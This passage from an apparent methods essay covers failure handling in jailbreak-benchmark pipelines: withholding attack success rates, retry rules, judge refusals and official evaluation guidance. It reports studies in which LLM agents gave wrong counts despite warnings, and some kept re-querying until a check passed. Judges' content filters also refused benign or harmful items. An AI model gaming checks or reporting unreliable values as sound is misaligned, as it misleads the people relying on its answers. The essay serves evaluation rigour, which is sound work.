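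A gate could also release every result and attach a warning to the doubtful ones. This takes less work and leaves the decision to the reader. The best evidence against it comes from AI agents that use data tools, not from safety benchmarks. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalog records matched two or three conditions. The agents had to query a web service with deliberate faults. For example, the service might ignore one condition and return too high a count while still reporting success (HTTP status 200).

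The harness, which is the code that runs the agent's tool calls, checked each count with extra queries. Suppose an agent asks for items that are in stock and red. The number of red items in stock plus the number of other items in stock must equal the total number in stock:

$$N(\text{in stock, red}) + N(\text{in stock, not red}) = N(\text{in stock})$$

If 100 items are in stock and the service ignores the color, both counts on the left are 100, so they add up to 200 instead of 100. The harness can therefore detect an error without having the right answer.

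Seven open-weight models did 36 tasks twice under each of six faults, and twice with no fault.

| What the harness did after a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned it, with a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

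The agents noticed the warning but usually gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the agents to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the count, that share was at most 4% for every model.

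Warnings also had mixed effects on newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. Across the three GPT-5.6 models that Dip and colleagues tested, warnings also lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%. Withholding left at most 1.4% of each model's answers wrong.

These percentages can't predict how often a safety team would publish a result that carries a warning. People may be more careful than agents, and a benchmark team can investigate a doubtful number before using it. But leaving the number visible seems likely to cause the same problem for safety teams. Scripts that build leaderboards often read the rate column and ignore the warning column, and a person who copies the rate into a slide may leave out the warning.

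The experiment also shows that deciding which counts to block requires good evidence. When a language-model judge made that decision without seeing the results of the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when it saw them. A benchmark gate should therefore rely on counts and records from the run. Asking another model whether an ASR looks plausible would probably achieve little.

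Dip and colleagues treat certain and uncertain evidence differently. Their harness withholds a value only if it fails an exact check, such as the sum above. Other checks come from patterns in earlier fault-free data and can raise false alarms. If such a pattern held in all $n$ fault-free examples, they estimate its false-alarm rate as

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

and withhold only if this is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. None of their patterns had that many, so these checks only produced warnings. In a benchmark, a missing identifier is exact evidence, and the gate can act on it alone. An ASR far below last month's is weaker evidence, since the model may really have improved, so it should prompt someone to look at the run without blocking it.

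Automatic repair proved risky in a separate test on six new kinds of fault. One version of the harness recalculated suspect counts by a different method, and another withheld them. The version that recalculated returned more correct counts (79 against 41 out of 216), but it also returned 102 wrong ones and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. A benchmark pipeline could make the same mistake if it fills in missing verdicts with guesses from a cheaper classifier and then reports a complete run. The pipeline should mark those guesses separately and count them as fallback parses.

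### Regrading and rerunning

When the gate returns "rerun", the team should repeat as little as possible. It should redo the parsing first, then the judge call, and rerun the attack only if the target call failed. If the team corrects the parser, it should apply the new version to every item, not only the missing ones. Inspect supports this because a team can run the target model first and score the saved log later, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*.

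Repeating the whole item when only the judge call failed can bias the ASR. Suppose the target model complies with an attack half the time. The judge call times out on 40% of the harmful responses, which tend to be long, and on none of the safe ones. If the pipeline starts the item again after every timeout, the target model writes a new response each time, and a safe one always gets through. Once every item has a verdict, the expected ASR is

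$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

instead of 50%. No verdict is missing, so the gate releases the result. Sending the saved response to the judge again would give 50% once the calls succeed.

This can happen in Inspect, whose `retry_on_error` setting can repeat a whole item, including the target model's response, after the judge's API fails, according to Inspect's scoring policy. UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results if some kinds of input fail more often, because those inputs get more chances. It advises checking whether retried items have significantly different results from the rest. A safety team could do this by comparing the attack success rates of the two groups. A difference would be a reason to look at the first responses, if the pipeline saved them, but it wouldn't prove bias, since items that fail may be harder to begin with.

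A team also has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because the chance of passing a flawed check rises with every try. If 5% of judge calls fail at random, a check that requires correct verdicts on all 30 known-harmful items passes 21% of the time, but the chance of at least one pass in five runs is 70%. Dip and colleagues saw a similar effect when their harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. Some agents kept sending new queries until one passed, and up to 24.8% of a model's answers were wrong.

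Shao and colleagues wrote detailed retry rules before collecting their data:

| Event | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Network error, timeout, server error or expired batch item | Sent the same request once more, if the reserve allowed |
| Unreadable, empty or cut-off reply, or a refusal | Flagged it, did not resend it, and kept it in the analysis with a preset value |
| Rate limit | Waited and resent, without using the reserve |
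| Changed model name, over 5% failures, or an empty reserve | Stopped the block of requests |

The reserve was 5% of the planned requests, calculated separately for each model and each part of the study. The main part had 11,904 requests per model and a reserve of 595, and the two smaller parts had reserves of 77 and 48. Each item can be replayed only once, and the reserve limits the total number of replays, which stops a run during a long outage.

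A safety benchmark could use these rules with two changes. First, the pipeline should store "no verdict" instead of a preset value. The preset value was the stated starting probability of the event that the models had to estimate, and a verdict has no equivalent. Second, the failure limit should be lower than 5% for many comparisons, because 20 missing verdicts out of 400 make the worst-case bounds 5 percentage points wide. Shao and colleagues stayed far below their limit, with 11 failures in 57,600 requests to the four commercial models.

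The researchers also had to change one rule during the study. OpenAI's content filter rejected four requests to GPT-6 Luna, although the prompts contained only abstract reports such as "The state is 1." As planned, the rejections stopped three blocks. The researchers resent each request once, and all four returned valid answers. They then decided to count later rejections as refusals without resending the requests. Nine more rejections followed, some of which might also have returned valid answers on a second try. Judges often refuse the same item repeatedly, as in the studies described earlier, but resending a rejected request once takes little effort and can reveal an inconsistent filter.

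Teams also need a rule to keep a batch from using up the budget halfway through. In the main study, Shao and colleagues reserved the highest possible cost of each batch before submitting it. In a later side experiment, Anthropic rejected their first batches for two Claude models because the account balance was too low, so the researchers switched to Google's Vertex AI. To compare the two services, they repeated 200 prompts per model. The answers, which were probabilities, agreed to within 0.001 on 198 prompts for Claude Opus 5.5 but on only 102 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of the disagreement is probably normal variation between calls. Still, a team that regrades items through another provider should also regrade some that already have a verdict.

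Every attempt should stay on disk, including the failed ones. Inspect writes a retried run to a new log, keeps the old one, and records the errors that led to each retry of an item. In Nakatsu and Wang's study, the summaries of all 30 completed runs matched the token counts of the individual calls and the records of the simulated negotiating partner. They also disclose three interrupted attempts but did not keep the agents' logs for them, so nobody can fully check whether those attempts were going differently from the runs that replaced them.

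### The cost of a strict gate

The extra judge calls are usually cheap. The ai-blackteam manual gives a cost of $0.001 per call, so grading 300 runs of 400 items would cost $120. Adding 40 known-answer items and 20 spare calls to each run would cost another $18. New attacks cost more, especially if each one makes hundreds of attempts. The largest expense is probably the time of the person who investigates a withheld run.

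False alarms take up the team's time, and more runs produce more of them. If a working judge grades each known-answer item correctly 99.9% of the time, a 30-item check that allows no mistakes will wrongly stop about 9 of 300 runs. The team can reduce false alarms by checking the record of each failed item. A default label or an API error is a real pipeline failure, even if a second call succeeds. A readable but wrong verdict may be a chance mistake, so the team can grade that item again before withholding the run.

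When the gate blocks a result, it withholds only the single rate and discards no verdicts. In the earlier example, the judge refused 6 of 400 items. The team keeps the 394 sound verdicts and can publish the worst-case bounds, which are 1.5 points apart. It can also still apply the pass rule for a fixed limit, since 6 missing verdicts may be too few to change the outcome.

The loss is greater when failures are common. With a fault present, Dip and colleagues' harness cut correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, mostly because it made the agent say that the count could not be determined. They estimate that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents with the harness would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. An assistant that gives no answer a third of the time may be frustrating to use. Withholding results is less of a problem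 for a benchmark team, which can usually repair the run and release the result a day later.

The most serious objection to a gate is that it may disproportionately remove the most harmful items and the most dangerous models, because judges may refuse to grade the most harmful responses. Suppose 16 of 20 models have an ASR of 20% and pass the gate, while four have an ASR of 50% and fail it because the judge refuses to grade their responses. The average over the released results is 20%, but the average over all 20 models is 26%. Leaving the four models off a leaderboard would make the field look safer than it is. The leaderboard should list them as "no result", with the reason and the bounds.

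A gate also gives teams an incentive to delete items that the judge fails to grade. If the judge's content filter keeps blocking malware requests, deleting them lets every run pass, but the benchmark then no longer tests malware. It is better to use another judge or a human grader for that category. If the team has neither, it can release results for the other categories and mark malware as "no result".

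### Official guidance on failed items

Official guidance covers record-keeping but doesn't give safety teams a numerical threshold for blocking results. The most relevant document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes nine countries and the European Union. Its document advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also recommends small trial runs before the full run, and reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs.

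The document advises evaluators to write up any problem they find, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and record what they did. It sets no maximum share of failed items and doesn't specify whether those items stay in the denominator. It also excludes safeguard and red-team testing from its scope, even automated refusal tests. Its advice on logs would work just as well for a jailbreak benchmark, but nobody could cite the document as a standard that such a benchmark has met.

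The US standards agency NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. European rules are more binding but also general. The international network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An ASR that fell because the judge was offline would hardly demonstrate internal validity, though the network's summary mentions no specific test for that.

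*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists checking whether an evaluation worked as intended as one purpose of log analysis. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release evaluation logs by default, with access controls where necessary. For a safety benchmark, controlled access would let outside evaluators recount the missing verdicts without making the harmful responses public.

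Until there is a common standard, a team can publish its gate's limits and a short account of each run. An account might read: "The attack success rate was 30.0%, with worst-case bounds of 30.0% to 31.0%. Of 400 planned items, 4 had no verdict (3 judge refusals and 1 timeout), and no other verdicts came from fallback parsing. We regraded 9 items and repeated no attacks. The judge graded all 40 known-answer items correctly."
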